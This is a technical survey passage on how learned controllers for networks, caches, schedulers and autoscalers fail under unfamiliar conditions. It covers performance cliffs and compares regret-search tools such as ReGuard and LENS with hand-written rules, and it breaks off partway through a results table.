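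*The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems* (Gohil, Dev and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar drop with data from Google's fleet. The models predicted how much memory bandwidth a mix of programs would use on a given type of server, which helps a scheduler avoid overloading the server. The 1.2 million samples came from four server types that together did most of the fleet's computing. The researchers trained six kinds of model on 75% of the samples, then tested them on the rest and on a fifth server type, code-named Amber, that was absent from training. The table gives the average percentage error for four of the models.

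| Model | Four familiar server types | Amber |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 6.6% | 56% |
| Neural network | 7.0% | 94% |
| Single decision tree | 7.4% | 57.2% |
| Linear regression | 8.5% | 73.2% |

Gohil and colleagues conclude that this inability to generalise keeps the models out of production. Linear regression failed too, even though it is just a weighted sum of its inputs and engineers can read the weights. Opacity therefore doesn't cause this kind of error, but it can make the error harder to foresee.

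A second experiment showed that new hardware is not always a problem. The researchers trained another neural network on only two of the four familiar server types. Its error on those two was 8.0%. The error was 12.8% and 11.8% on the other two, whose data had a similar distribution, and 56% on Amber, whose data had a different distribution.

### Newer controllers

Better models have not removed the problem. He and Liu compared Pensieve with two later learned video controllers, Merina and PaMoE. On test data like the training data, the three were nearly tied and all beat RobustMPC, a hand-written controller. They then tested the controllers on nine families of networks, five of them from the training distribution. A learned controller was the best on all five of those, but on only one of the other four. On one set of 5G networks, the best learned controller scored 1.58, while FDASH, a hand-written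 controller, scored 4.03. Hand-written controllers can also do badly in unfamiliar conditions. FDASH had by far the worst score in the comparison, −13.5 on a set of Wi-Fi networks.

A fixed model sometimes still performs well when conditions change. *MANTA* (2026) tested a learned system that decides which data to keep in a computer's fast memory. Without retraining it, the developers ran two graph-analysis programs for ten times as many steps as in training. On one program, the system still beat a rival when fast memory was scarce and roughly tied with it when there was more. On the other, it lost its lead, which the developers attribute to a change in how the program accessed memory in its later phases.

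Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *NetRL*, got a better result with a video controller built on a language model. They trained it on recordings of US broadband connections, then tested it without further training on two artificial sets of harder conditions. Its score fell from 0.89 on the original test to 0.53 on one set and 0.68 on the other. BOLA, the hand-written rule that scored best on the original test, fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and 0.56. Both lost about the same proportion of their score, and the learned controller stayed ahead. The tests were simulated, and the scores are averages, which can hide rare collapses.

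Google's HardwareDx provides the strongest evidence of successful transfer because its results come from production. Wen and colleagues trained the diagnostic model on machines with H100 processors, then adapted it to the newer H200 with a small amount of data. When the H200 became generally available, the model's accuracy on repair jobs was 72.2%, against 59.6% for Google's hand-maintained rules. An earlier model without the H100 training reached only 52.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, since their figures include improvements that engineers made later. However, the H200 is closely related to the H100, so this case is more like the two similar server types in the experiment by Gohil and colleagues than like Amber. Mistakes in diagnosis are also relatively easy to correct, because technicians retest each machine after a repair and try again if the diagnosis was wrong.

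### Broader training data

If models fail because their training data lack certain conditions, engineers can add those conditions. According to *CCLab* (2026), Orca, a learned congestion controller, performs poorly under harsh conditions because it was trained on fairly stable bandwidth. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's settings widely during training. It helps in robotics. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to fly racing drones. Without random variation in the simulated drones, the network failed on real ones. More variation made it more robust but slower.

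*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) recommends training mobile phone network controllers in varied simulations, but warns that unrestricted variation produces impossible cases, such as radio signals that lose no strength over distance. Such variation can also make rewards fluctuate so much that training never stabilizes. Experts can restrict the simulator to plausible conditions, but the training data will then omit whatever they consider implausible or have not thought of.

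Retraining a model on hard cases can make it perform worse on others. When Hè and colleagues continued training Sage on difficult scenarios, it recovered only part of the throughput lost in the scenario where it had collapsed, and its throughput on the normal benchmarks fell. Training on new conditions can also erase what a model learned about old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Hamadanian and colleagues avoid it by training a separate controller for each type of workload and switching between them. That requires a detector that recognises the current workload. They found that general-purpose detectors performed poorly on realistic traffic, and that the detector worked better when engineers used their knowledge of the system to choose its inputs.

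Operators can also retrain on fresh data as conditions change. In the Puffer project, as Rotman recounts, researchers retrained a controller every day on the previous fourteen days of real traffic. Meta retrains LEAP every night on the last 30 days of data. Over 30 consecutive nights, between 73.5% and 80.6% of its predictions for the following day were within 20% of the true speed. But Askari and colleagues require a new hardware type to run real jobs before LEAP ranks it. Retraining corrects errors only after the new conditions arrive. Meta can tolerate the delay because a job on the wrong hardware still finishes, at a higher cost. Retraining would not help an operator whose first bad decision in new conditions takes down a service.

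## Performance cliffs and how to find them

A performance cliff is a large loss of performance caused by a small change in conditions. It worries operators more than a gradual decline because it leaves no time to switch back to the old controller.

Suppose three controllers run on a network at five levels of packet loss, from light to heavy. The scores below show how cliffs differ from other kinds of bad performance.

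| Packet loss | Share of time | Controller A | Controller B | Controller C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 24.5% | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| Level 2 | 24.5% | 98 | 105 | 80 |
| Level 3 | 24.5% | 96 | 104 | 60 |
| Level 4 | 24.5% | 94 | 104 | 40 |
| Level 5 | 2% | 92 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | | 96.9 | 102.8 | 69.0 |

B has the best average, so it would do best in a benchmark. But it has a cliff between levels 4 and 5, where it loses 84 points after losing one point over all the earlier steps. A declines gradually, by two points a step. C has the same worst score as B but no cliff, because it loses 20 points at every step and an operator would notice the decline long before level 5.

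If there were a sixth level at which the cable was cut, all three controllers would score 0. A's score would fall from 92 to 0 in one step, but its regret would be zero because no controller could have done better. At level 5, B and C each have a regret of 72 because A's score of 92 was achievable. Regret therefore identifies avoidable losses but doesn't show whether they were abrupt. To show that a loss is a cliff, engineers also have to measure the controller under slightly milder conditions.

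B's lead depends on level 5 staying rare. If level 5 takes up a share *q* of the time and the other levels split the rest equally, B's average lead over A is

7.5 × (1 − q) − 72 × q

which is positive only while *q* is below about 9.4%.

### Cliffs in hand-written systems

Performance cliffs predate learned controllers. Jain and Ramakrishnan described one in *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer, Part I* (1998), a report whose text goes back to the 1980s. As computers send more data into a network, throughput rises until the network reaches its capacity, then levels off while queues build up. When the queues overflow, throughput can drop suddenly towards zero, at a point they called the cliff. They recommended running the network at an earlier point, the knee, where throughput divided by response time is highest. Beyond the knee, extra load adds a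 lot of delay and little throughput.

Caches can have particularly sharp performance cliffs. A cache keeps copies of data in fast memory, and a hit is a request that finds its data there. Under the common LRU rule, a full cache discards the data that has gone unused the longest. *Cliffhanger* (Cidon, Eisenman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an application that repeatedly reads through a 10 MB database in order. With 9 MB of cache, LRU always discards an item before the application returns to it, so the hit rate is 0%. With 10 MB, everything fits and the hit rate is 100%. In a week of recordings from a commercial caching service, 6 of the 20 busiest applications on a server had cliffs. A program that assumed there were no cliffs when dividing memory among an application's data reduced one application's hit rate from 99.5% to 74.7%.

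Databases have cliffs at the same kind of boundary. In results presented by HP Labs (2009), sorting slowed gradually in one database as the data grew, while another had a cliff where the data no longer fitted in memory. Changing the memory size moved the cliff. Kuiper, Groß and colleagues describe a similar cliff in joins, which match the rows of one table with those of another. When the data outgrow memory, many databases switch to a much slower algorithm. Their design instead adapts a single method to the available memory. Graefe, Kuno and Wiener (2009), in *Visualizing the robustness of query execution*, had already proposed a definition of robustness that fits such cases: the ability to run a given plan efficiently in conditions that were not expected when the database chose the plan.

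Such cliffs can be hard to avoid even when the whole system is open to inspection. *Enhancing Programmability, Portability, and Performance with Rich Cross-Layer Abstractions* (2019) finds them throughout programs for graphics processors and attributes them to the rigid way the hardware allocates resources. In one program, speed changed sharply with the number of threads the programmer grouped together, and the cliffs moved when the compiler gave each thread more or less register space. Their position also depends on input data and the processor model.

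Zheng and Yang (2026), in *SR-Gadgets*, turned the idea into a number. They measure how often a cache misses at many sizes and look for a flat stretch of the curve followed by a steep one. Their score is

C = average drop per step on the steep stretch ÷ average drop per step on the flat stretch

A smooth curve scores about 1, and a score of 5 or more counts as a severe cliff. By that standard, 52.0% of production recordings had a severe cliff under SIEVE, a hand-written caching rule, and 36.9% had one under ARC, another such rule. Calculated the same way, controller B scores 84 ÷ ⅓ = 252, while A and C both score 1. The score measures only abruptness. A controller that lost 0.01 points at each of several steps and then one point would score 100, though the loss would be too small to matter. A test for cliffs in a controller therefore also needs a threshold for the size of the loss.

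Zheng and Yang also traced the cause of the cliffs by modifying LIRS, a caching rule from 2002 that has very few of them. Cliffs appeared when they changed how LIRS treats new data while the cache is still filling up. Adding the corresponding LIRS behaviour to two other rules, 2Q and S3-FIFO, cut the number of recordings with severe cliffs by 79.2% and 76.6%. Engineers can make this kind of diagnosis because they can change one line of a rule and leave the others alone. They can still misunderstand a rule they can read, though, and had long credited the success of LIRS to a different part of its design.

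In most of these systems, the cliff occurs where a quantity that engineers can name crosses a limit, such as when the data outgrows the memory. A neural network has no such named quantity, but it can still produce a cliff in at least two ways. First, a controller that picks the highest-scoring action may switch to a very different one when a tiny change in the inputs reverses the order of the top two. Second, because each action affects the next inputs, one bad choice can lead to others, as when an oversized download drains a video player's buffer.

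### A search for avoidable failures

Engineers who cannot tell directly where a cliff is have to search for it. ReGuard, built by Hè and colleagues, looks for scenarios in which a learned controller does far worse than it could have done. It tries to maximise the regret R(e) = J\*(e) − J(e), taking J\*(e) from the best of several reference controllers. This requires searching for the worst scenario and, within each scenario, for the best reference controller.

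1. The operator sets limits on what counts as realistic, such as a ceiling on packet loss or on how fast bandwidth may change.
2. A search program chooses the network conditions for the next short interval.
3. The learned controller and the references each face those conditions in a separate copy of the network, so that one controller's queues cannot affect another's results.
4. The search program receives the measured regret as its reward, so outages earn it nothing. Through reinforcement learning, it gets better at building scenarios with a large gap.

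The references differ by controller. Sage, the learned congestion controller, is compared with the hand-written rules BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Park, which assigns jobs to servers, is also compared with simple rules, such as sending each job to the server that will finish it soonest. Pensieve, the video controller, is compared with a program that knows the bandwidth for the next few pieces of video and tries every combination of quality levels. No real controller knows the future bandwidth, so no replacement could avoid the part of Pensieve's measured regret that comes from not knowing it.

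### What the guarantee certifies

ReGuard comes with a theorem. Let *ẽ* be the scenario that the search returns and *e\** the one with the highest true regret. Then

R(ẽ) ≥ R(e\*) − ε − δ

Here ε is the amount by which the search falls short of the largest gap it could have measured, and δ is the amount by which the reference falls short of the best possible one in the worst scenario. The proof takes three steps, with R̂ standing for measured regret:

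R(ẽ) ≥ R̂(ẽ) ≥ R̂(e\*) − ε ≥ R(e\*) − δ − ε

The first inequality holds because a weak reference can only make the gap look too small. The second restates the definition of ε, and the third restates the definition of δ.

If the search finds a gap of 60 points, the controller has a failure at least that large, whatever ε and δ are. If ε and δ added up to at most 5, the worst gap would be between 60 and 65. But nobody knows ε for a search of this kind, and Hè and colleagues do not claim that any particular learning algorithm keeps it small. The theorem is therefore much more useful for rejecting a controller than for approving one, because a search that finds nothing may have been a poor one.

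The formula also covers only scenarios within the operator's limits, so the guarantee excludes any condition the operator thought impossible. It contains no probabilities, although the break-even calculation for adopting a controller needs one. It compares controllers within a scenario rather than comparing that scenario with a slightly milder one, so it cannot distinguish a performance cliff from a gradual decline.

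### Large gaps and true cliffs

Hè and colleagues report that, in the scenarios they found, the three controllers lost 43–64% of the achievable performance. The average gap was 63.8% for Sage and 43.5% for Park, compared with 1.7% and 0.3% under normal conditions. The detailed results for Pensieve are on a logarithmic scale and work out to a gap about 5,600 times the normal one. Random testing was less effective but still exposed an average gap of 40.7% for Sage.

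Pensieve's failure looks least like a cliff, because it made a real mistake but in conditions close to an outage. Through long periods of scarce bandwidth, it kept requesting higher quality than the connection could deliver. Its requests averaged 423 kilobits per second, while the all-knowing reference averaged 301. In the most extreme case, it requested the top quality, 4,300 kilobits per second, over a link carrying 1 kilobit per second. At that speed, even a four-second piece at the lowest quality takes 20 minutes to arrive, so a viewer would have given up with either controller. The top-quality piece takes almost five hours, which explains how the gap could become so enormous.

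Park's failure occurred in much more ordinary conditions. The cluster had ten servers of different speeds. In one scenario, a few short bursts of large jobs interrupted a stream of small ones. Park sent 97.3% of the smallest jobs to slow servers, most of them to Server 1. The rule that picks the server that would finish the job earliest sent 81.1% of the same jobs to fast servers. Across all the scenarios that the search found, Park sent 76.3% of jobs to Server 1, up from 5.6% on normal workloads, although at least one fast server was idle at 98.0% of Park's decisions. This is strong evidence that the loss was avoidable. The experiment did not measure how Park behaves on workloads halfway between the normal ones and these, so we can't tell whether the loss is a cliff.

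For Sage, the answer differs between two scenarios. In one, the bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second. Sage cut the amount of data it kept in transit from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to get back to half the earlier level. BBR took 50 milliseconds. Cutting back was reasonable on such a slow link, but Sage recovered too slowly. When the bandwidth returned after the longest slow spell, BBR had more than 1,000 packets in transit within a second, while Sage needed almost two seconds to pass 100. This is a large gap but not a cliff, because a thirtyfold drop in bandwidth is a large change.

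In the other scenario, a fast link occasionally loses packets, and Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. Because such a link differs little from a fast link that loses no packets, this large drop is the most likely cliff among the failures that ReGuard uncovered. Confirming it would require measuring Sage's throughput at several loss rates between zero and the rate in the scenario.

Such a check takes little work once a search has found the failure. Engineers can build nine scenarios that lead in equal steps from a normal scenario to the bad one, then run the learned controller and its comparator in all eleven. If the performance gap between the two grows evenly, the decline is gradual. If most of the gap appears between two neighbouring scenarios, there is a cliff, and further runs between them will locate its edge. The test covers only one route between two scenarios, so an even decline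 does not rule out a cliff elsewhere. Operators can still use it to learn whether a monitoring system could have given a warning in this case.

### Retraining and protective rules

Training a controller further on the scenarios in which it failed can worsen its performance under normal conditions. For Sage, this retraining also recovered only part of the lost throughput. Hè and colleagues found the same side effect on normal performance in all three controllers. Depending on the retraining method, the gap under normal conditions grew by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about 15-fold for Sage. They attribute this to neural networks using the same parameters for different inputs.

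*CCLab* avoided that outcome when it retrained Orca, another learned congestion controller, on bandwidth patterns that an adversarial program had generated to degrade its performance. Under such patterns, Orca's use of the available bandwidth rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, and its results on ordinary traffic changed by less than 1%. Orca's failures in this experiment were much milder than Sage's, which may have made them easier to correct. The retraining procedures also differed, because Sage learns from recordings rather than by trial and error.

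ReGuard leaves the network's parameters alone and adds rules that correct some of its decisions. To write them, the system goes back through the failure scenarios and compares the learned controller's choices with those of the reference that did better. It labels each situation with one of three instructions: leave the decision alone, back off, or push harder. A second program then looks for short combinations of thresholds that predict the label. One of the rules for Sage amounts to this:

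The rule is to push harder when packet loss has just jumped into the top 5% of normal measurements while delay is in the lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth.

The rule makes sense to a network engineer. Low delay means no queue has built up, so the losses probably do not come from congestion and Sage does not need to slow down. The correction is a small fixed step up or down. For Park, the rules instead produce a list of acceptable servers, and Park chooses among them using its own preferences. One rule, for example, applies when a small job arrives while Server 1 has a backlog and a particular fast server is lightly loaded. When no rule applies, the controller's decision stands.

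The first set of rules closed 85.0% of the gap for Pensieve, 80.0% for Sage and 79.1% for Park. Hè and colleagues then searched for new failures in the protected controllers, added them to the collection and derived the rules again. For Sage, the average gap the search could find fell from 63.8% to 15.3% after one round and 3.8% after two. The gap under normal conditions also shrank, by 19% to 36%. The rules protected unevenly against scenarios from other search tools, closing 98.5% of the gap in one such set for Sage but only 22% in one for Pensieve.

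These results are strong for a remedy that needs no retraining, but they have limitations. The 3.8% gap is only what the same search method could still find, and the unknown ε applies to the later rounds too. The experiments with Sage also did not measure fairness between connections that share a link. This matters because the rules often amount to sending data more aggressively, so the extra throughput might come partly at the expense of other traffic.

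Threshold rules can also create jumps. Sage's correction is small and fixed, but one rule for Pensieve caps quality at the lowest level, 300 kilobits per second, whenever four measurements are all past their limits. A slight change in one measurement can then move the decision from a high quality to the lowest. Unlike with a cliff inside the neural network, an engineer can read where the threshold lies and test on both sides of it.

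### Verification, grey-box analysis and LENS

A search can miss the worst scenario, so formal verification would be better. It proves mathematically that a property holds for every case in a given range, for instance that a controller always uses at least half of the available bandwidth. But it needs a precise model of the controller and its surroundings. Hè and colleagues point out that for Sage, this would include the neural network, the way Linux spaces out packets, the timing of acknowledgements and the growth of queues over hundreds of round trips. They consider this intractable in practice.

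Verification is more feasible when the property is narrow. Canopy, a learned congestion controller, has verification built into its training to make it meet chosen requirements. When *CCLab*'s adversarial program varied the bandwidth, Canopy's bandwidth use fell by 7%, compared with 12% for Orca, which has no such verification. The result is encouraging, but other differences between the controllers may have contributed to the gap. Canopy's requirements are also specific to congestion control, so they would not carry over to a job scheduler.

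Grey-box analysis works with partial access to the system. It typically uses gradients, which measure how much a system's output changes when each input changes slightly, to search for inputs with a larger performance gap. In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues (2024) applied such a tool to a learned system for traffic engineering, the task of dividing traffic among the paths of a large network. They found a case in which the system performed six times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than its designers had found.

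Gradients have two weaknesses in this role. First, if the search alters a controller's measurements directly, it can produce combinations that no network could generate, such as heavy losses from overflowing queues on an uncongested link. Second, the gradient is close to zero on the flat stretch before a cliff, so it doesn't reveal the drop ahead. Cidon and colleagues describe the same problem in programs that adjust cache sizes by following the local slope, which can get stuck just before the size at which the hit rate would jump.

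Even partial access is often unavailable when the controller is a large language model that runs on a vendor's computers. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) introduces LENS for such systems. LENS needs only to submit inputs and score the answers. It starts from a valid input, such as a table of traffic demand from each site to every other site. A reinforcement-learning program edits the table, and LENS replaces any invalid result with the nearest valid one. The program's reward is the gap between the language model's solution and the best possible solution, which a conventional solver calculates.

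With hundreds of numbers to adjust, an ordinary search tends to find the rough shape of a bad input and then stall. LENS therefore works in stages. It scores each number *i* in the current input by

importance of i = current gap − average gap after replacing i with other valid values

then freezes the numbers with high scores and goes on searching among the rest. In tests against the same search without stages, this raised the gap it found by between 50% and 1,000%.

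One target was LMTE, a traffic-engineering system built around a language model, which had scored above 99.5% on its test data. LENS found traffic demands for which LMTE fell short of the optimum by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. The gap shrank to 15.4% when the search was limited to traffic in which no single demand, and no total, was larger than the largest in the training data. For Teal, a learned system without a language model, input limits reduced the gap from 64.7% to 9.4%. Most of the gap in each case therefore came from traffic unlike anything in training, and an operator who reads such a result should ask what limits were placed on the search. A shortfall of 15% of capacity is still serious for a system that looked nearly perfect in testing.

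A second target comes closer to showing a cliff. It was a language model that Alizadeh and colleagues had trained to choose which jobs to run on a cluster of 200 graphics processors. On the test set, its solutions were never more than 4 units of throughput below the optimum. LENS found inputs with gaps above 100 units, more than 25 times the largest gap in the test set, even though the researchers required every input to stay close to some example in the training data. These results have both features of a cliff, a large loss and a small distance from familiar inputs, but they don't include a direct comparison between each bad input and its nearest harmless neighbour.

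In LENS's experiments, each input leads to one decision and a solver can calculate the true optimum, so there is no error from a weak reference. LENS does not include a theorem or a repair method, however. ReGuard deals with congestion control, which involves a long series of decisions that affect one another, so it has to use the best of a few known rules as its reference.

ReGuard's theorem depends on a search of unknown quality, and LENS did pass a test relevant to that weakness. Given a mathematical model of demand pinning, a hand-written traffic-engineering rule, engineers can use a tool called MetaOpt to calculate the rule's provably worst case. LENS had no such model and took longer, but it eventually found an equally large gap. A black-box search can reach the true worst case, at least for one simple rule on one network. Nobody has a proven worst case for the language models to compare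 the search results with.

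## Whether learned controllers fail worse than the rules they would replace

Hand-written rules have caused serious problems in production, although the argument for keeping them assumes that they fail less badly than learned controllers would.

Slack published Laura Nolan's account of its outage on 4 January 2021. Slack's autoscaler added and removed servers based on two measurements, processor use and the share of busy worker threads. That morning, an overloaded part of Amazon's network began dropping packets. Slack's servers spent more time waiting for replies, so their processor use fell, and the autoscaler removed servers that the service needed. The waiting requests then tied up worker threads, and the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes. This overloaded the program that prepares new servers, leaving most of them unfinished for a time. Slack took more than two hours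 to get enough servers running again.

The network started the outage and the autoscaler made it worse. Engineers could reconstruct each step afterwards because they could read the rules, but evidently nobody had foreseen the combination. Judoscale's *Post-mortem* describes a simpler fault at the company, which sells autoscaling. Its program looked up the latest measurement without checking whether the timestamp was in the future. After a measurement dated far ahead got in, the program added no capacity for 12 hours.

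Such cases don't show whether a learned controller would have done better. That takes an experiment in which both face the same trouble.

### Nine predictions

A common explanation for slow adoption is that messy production conditions degrade the performance of learned controllers more than that of rules. Khilji and colleagues tested this in simulators by comparing each of three influential systems with the strongest baseline included in its published code.

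| System | What it decides | Comparator | Measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | Which waiting jobs to start on a cluster | Tetris\*, a rule for packing jobs onto machines | Slowdown: a job's total time divided by its time without waiting |
| Decima | Which stage of which job to run next, when some stages depend on others | A fixed division of machines among jobs | Average completion time |
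| Rossi | How many copies of a service to run, and how large | A threshold rule | Cost: 90% missed service targets, 9% resources, 1% reconfigurations |

DeepRM (2016) and Decima (2019) are neural networks. Rossi (2019), known by its first author's name, keeps its estimates in a table instead and continues to learn while it runs.

Khilji and colleagues tested each system under three disturbances. The first was late measurements, which occur in production because monitoring software has to collect and average the data. They used a delay of 10 seconds for DeepRM and Rossi, based on Google's Borg cluster manager. For Decima, they set the delay with a parameter, λ, using the highest value for which its simulator is calibrated.

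The second disturbance made very long jobs more common. For DeepRM and Rossi, the researchers replaced exponentially distributed job lengths with a Pareto distribution whose exponent is 1.5. The chance that a job lasts more than *x* times the average is then

exponential: e^(−x)  Pareto: (3x)^(−1.5)

About one job in 22,000 is more than 10 times the mean size under an exponential distribution, compared with one in 164 under a Pareto distribution with shape 1.5. For Decima, a learned cluster scheduler, the job mix was shifted towards the larger jobs found in records from Alibaba's clusters.

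The third corrupted the learned controller's inputs, while the comparators still received the true values. An attack program computed which small change to the inputs would most alter the decision, then applied it. Rossi's table groups measurements into ranges, so there the attack moved some measurements into a different range.

For each of the nine combinations, the researchers ran the two controllers 30 times under matched conditions and calculated

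Δ = comparator's score − learned controller's score

Lower scores are better, so a positive Δ favours the learned controller. The predicted average Δ was negative in all nine cases. The predictions, comparators, disturbance strengths and statistical test were fixed in a timestamped document before any disturbed run, so the conditions could not be chosen later to suit the argument.

The test estimates how likely a result at least this extreme would be if the two controllers were equally good. Each of the 30 differences would then be as likely to be positive as negative, so a program flips their signs at random 100,000 times and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one. If all 30 differences point the same way, random flips would match that only about once in a billion tries. Because running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, the researchers also applied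 Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the nine probabilities to be below 0.05 ÷ 9, the next below 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on.

| Average Δ | No disturbance | Delay | Longer jobs | Corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Decima | 3.0% ahead | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
| Rossi | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held both concern Rossi, which was already losing to the threshold rule before the disturbance.

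The criterion was also looser than the question. A negative Δ shows that the learned controller is behind, not that it has lost more ground than its comparator. DeepRM's lead shrank slightly when its inputs were wrong, from 24.5 to 23.6, but the prediction counts as a failure because DeepRM stayed ahead. (The change is too small to distinguish from chance.)

### Why the learned controllers came out ahead

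In several cases the comparator collapsed for reasons unrelated to the learned controller, so Khilji and colleagues do not conclude that the learned controllers are robust. Under delay, decisions by Tetris\* were often impossible to carry out by the time they were due to take effect, and the test program then did nothing, which happened in 68.6% of steps. When the researchers had the program start the first job that fitted instead, DeepRM's lead over Tetris\* fell by about 63%. The remaining lead was still larger than DeepRM's lead without the delay, but most of the original lead under delay came from how the test program handled impossible decisions.

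Decima did better on average with longer jobs, but it won only 16 of the 30 pairs, and a few very large differences produced that advantage.

Corrupted inputs changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of the states checked and Rossi's in 20.9% of steps, but hardly affected the total scores. One possible reason is that many actions are almost equally good, so a wrong choice makes little difference. To test this, Khilji and colleagues retrained DeepRM with three visible jobs to choose from instead of ten. Corruption did no more damage than before, which is evidence against this explanation, and they have no other.

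### A cliff in a readable rule

The largest result, Rossi's lead of 965 cost units under delay, came from a fault in the threshold rule. This kind of rule adds capacity when measured use rises above an upper limit and removes it when use falls below a lower one. An invented example shows how late measurements affect it. A service has three copies when its load rises to the most that three copies can handle. At each step, the rule adds one copy if the measured load per copy is above 70% and removes one if it is below 50%.

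| Age of the measurement | Number of copies in the long run | Highest load per copy in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Current | steady at 5 | 60% |
| 1 step | steady at 6 | 50% |
| 2 steps | swings between 4 and 7 | 75% |
| 3 steps | swings between 3 and 8 | 100% |
| 4 steps | swings between 2 and 9 | 150% |
| 5 steps | swings between 1 and 10 | 300% |

When its measurements are five steps old, the rule keeps adding copies for five steps after it has enough, because the measurements still show the earlier overload. Later it receives measurements from when there were too many copies, and it removes copies until only one is left, with three times the work it can handle. This cycle repeats for as long as the load lasts.

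The rule in the Rossi experiment behaved in the same way. With a 10-second delay, it swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies, and the load repeatedly reached about three times capacity. With a delay of up to 2 seconds it was competitive with Rossi, but from 5 seconds on its cost rose sharply. The rule therefore had a performance cliff even though its code was readable, but that readability allowed engineers to find the cause and a remedy.

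Deployed autoscalers already have remedies for such swings, which the Kubernetes documentation calls thrashing or flapping. To suppress them, Kubernetes takes the previous five minutes into account before removing copies, and it applies a 10% tolerance. Google Cloud's *Understand autoscaler decisions* describes a limit on how many machines its autoscaler may remove in a given time, such as ten in 20 minutes.

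Khilji and colleagues therefore built a controller to the Kubernetes specification, with both protections and a target of 50% use, and repeated the Rossi experiments.

| Rossi's average lead (cost units) | Over the supplied threshold rule | Over the Kubernetes-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| 10-second delay | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Longer jobs | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Corrupted inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

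Rossi's lead under delay shrank about 42-fold. It was still cheaper in all 30 delayed runs, but the Kubernetes-style rule did better in the other three conditions. Across eight combinations of the rule's target and memory settings, Rossi's lead under delay never exceeded 62 units, and it disappeared at every target of 60% or above.

Without any disturbance (first row), the crude threshold rule beat Rossi by 54 units more than the Kubernetes-style rule did, so the protections against flapping reduce performance in normal conditions. A researcher who compared the two hand-written rules only in those conditions would have chosen the threshold rule, which has the performance cliff.

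Comparison with the more realistic Kubernetes-style rule does not support the original prediction either. Rossi was 31.6 units behind that rule without the delay and 23.0 ahead with it, so the delay worsened the rule's result by about 55 units more than Rossi's. This may be partly because Rossi keeps learning. A version with learning switched off lost to the threshold rule by 233.7 units under the same delay, though it had also performed poorly without a delay.

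Operators would also care about how often each controller changes the configuration. In undisturbed runs, Rossi did so about 1,500 times per test window, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. Reconfigurations make up only 1% of the cost score, so this difference barely affects the total. Raising their weight to 0.30 increased the threshold rule's lead about fivefold.

### Decima's 21%

In Decima's best-known result, its designers reported that it cut average completion time by at least 21% compared with tuned hand-written schedulers on a real 25-machine cluster. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that discusses learned scheduling, adds that the gain was close to twofold under heavy load.

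Khilji and colleagues could not check Decima's reported 21% improvement because the published code includes a simulator but not the cluster software. The code also lacks Graphene, one of the strongest schedulers in the original simulations. They trained Decima for the full 10,000 rounds and got a 3.0% improvement over the fixed division of machines, the strongest comparator they could run. This doesn't refute the original claim, which concerned other comparators on real hardware.

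They also wrote a scheduler that favours the job with the least work remaining, and Decima beat it in all four conditions. That result adds little, because the new scheduler was apparently weaker than the fixed division in this simulator. They call it a stronger comparator, since it takes dependencies between stages into account and reassigns idle machines, but with corrupted inputs, which affect only Decima, Decima led it by about 150,000 units and led the fixed division by about 2,000.

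Whether Decima or the fixed division finished jobs faster depended on the length of the delay. At λ = 1.0, Decima was 24% to 40% faster in all 30 pairs. At λ = 0.25, the fixed division was faster in 24 of the 30, a result very unlikely to be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.003). An experiment at only one of these levels would have strongly favored one method and missed the reversal. Khilji and colleagues looked for a rounding error in the way they generated the delays and found none. Each level used its own random delays, so the results do not trace a smooth curve.

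### Recent tests against stronger rivals

The most direct follow-up is in autoscaling. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms with the Kubernetes formula at a target of 70%. Zhang had also led the work on KIScaler, the learned autoscaler that was tested only on its training patterns. In the new study, every learned controller was trained on one irregular traffic pattern and tested on that pattern and five others, with five training runs per algorithm. Among controllers that kept the service usable, the Kubernetes formula was the cheapest on all six patterns. The formula and the two best learned controllers, PPO and SAC, met every service target on three patterns, but their results differed on the other three.

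| Average number of missed targets | Kubernetes-style rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular traffic (used in training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 |

The learned controllers were not trained on bursts, but PPO still missed 54% fewer targets than the rule on them, at 24% higher cost. On the sudden spike, the rule missed the fewest targets on average, although the paper's abstract says it trailed the best learned controllers on that pattern. The results for PPO and SAC varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance. Another algorithm, DDPG, learned to run a single copy whatever the load and missed hundreds of targets on most patterns. This was far worse than the rule's result on any pattern, but any test would have exposed the problem.

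These results come from a simulator, and the rule Zhang and colleagues describe lacks Kubernetes' five-minute memory. Real Kubernetes would probably have handled repeated bursts better, at a higher cost.

Even a baseline named after a real autoscaler may not behave like it. *Learning to Remember* (2026), which presents another learned autoscaler, reports that the Kubernetes autoscaler missed large spikes entirely because of a waiting period. By default, Kubernetes applies this period only when removing copies, so either the experiment used other settings or something else caused the missed spikes.

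Tests on physical machines are rarer. In *Fair Comparison of Scheduling Algorithms on Heterogeneous Edge Clusters*, Wang, Sedlak and colleagues (2026) ran six controllers on a small cluster that analysed traffic video. The table shows how often four of the controllers met the targets for delay, frame rate and detection quality when the cluster had eight machines.

| Controller | Light load | Heavy load |
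|---|---|---|
| DQN (learned) | 90% | 46% |
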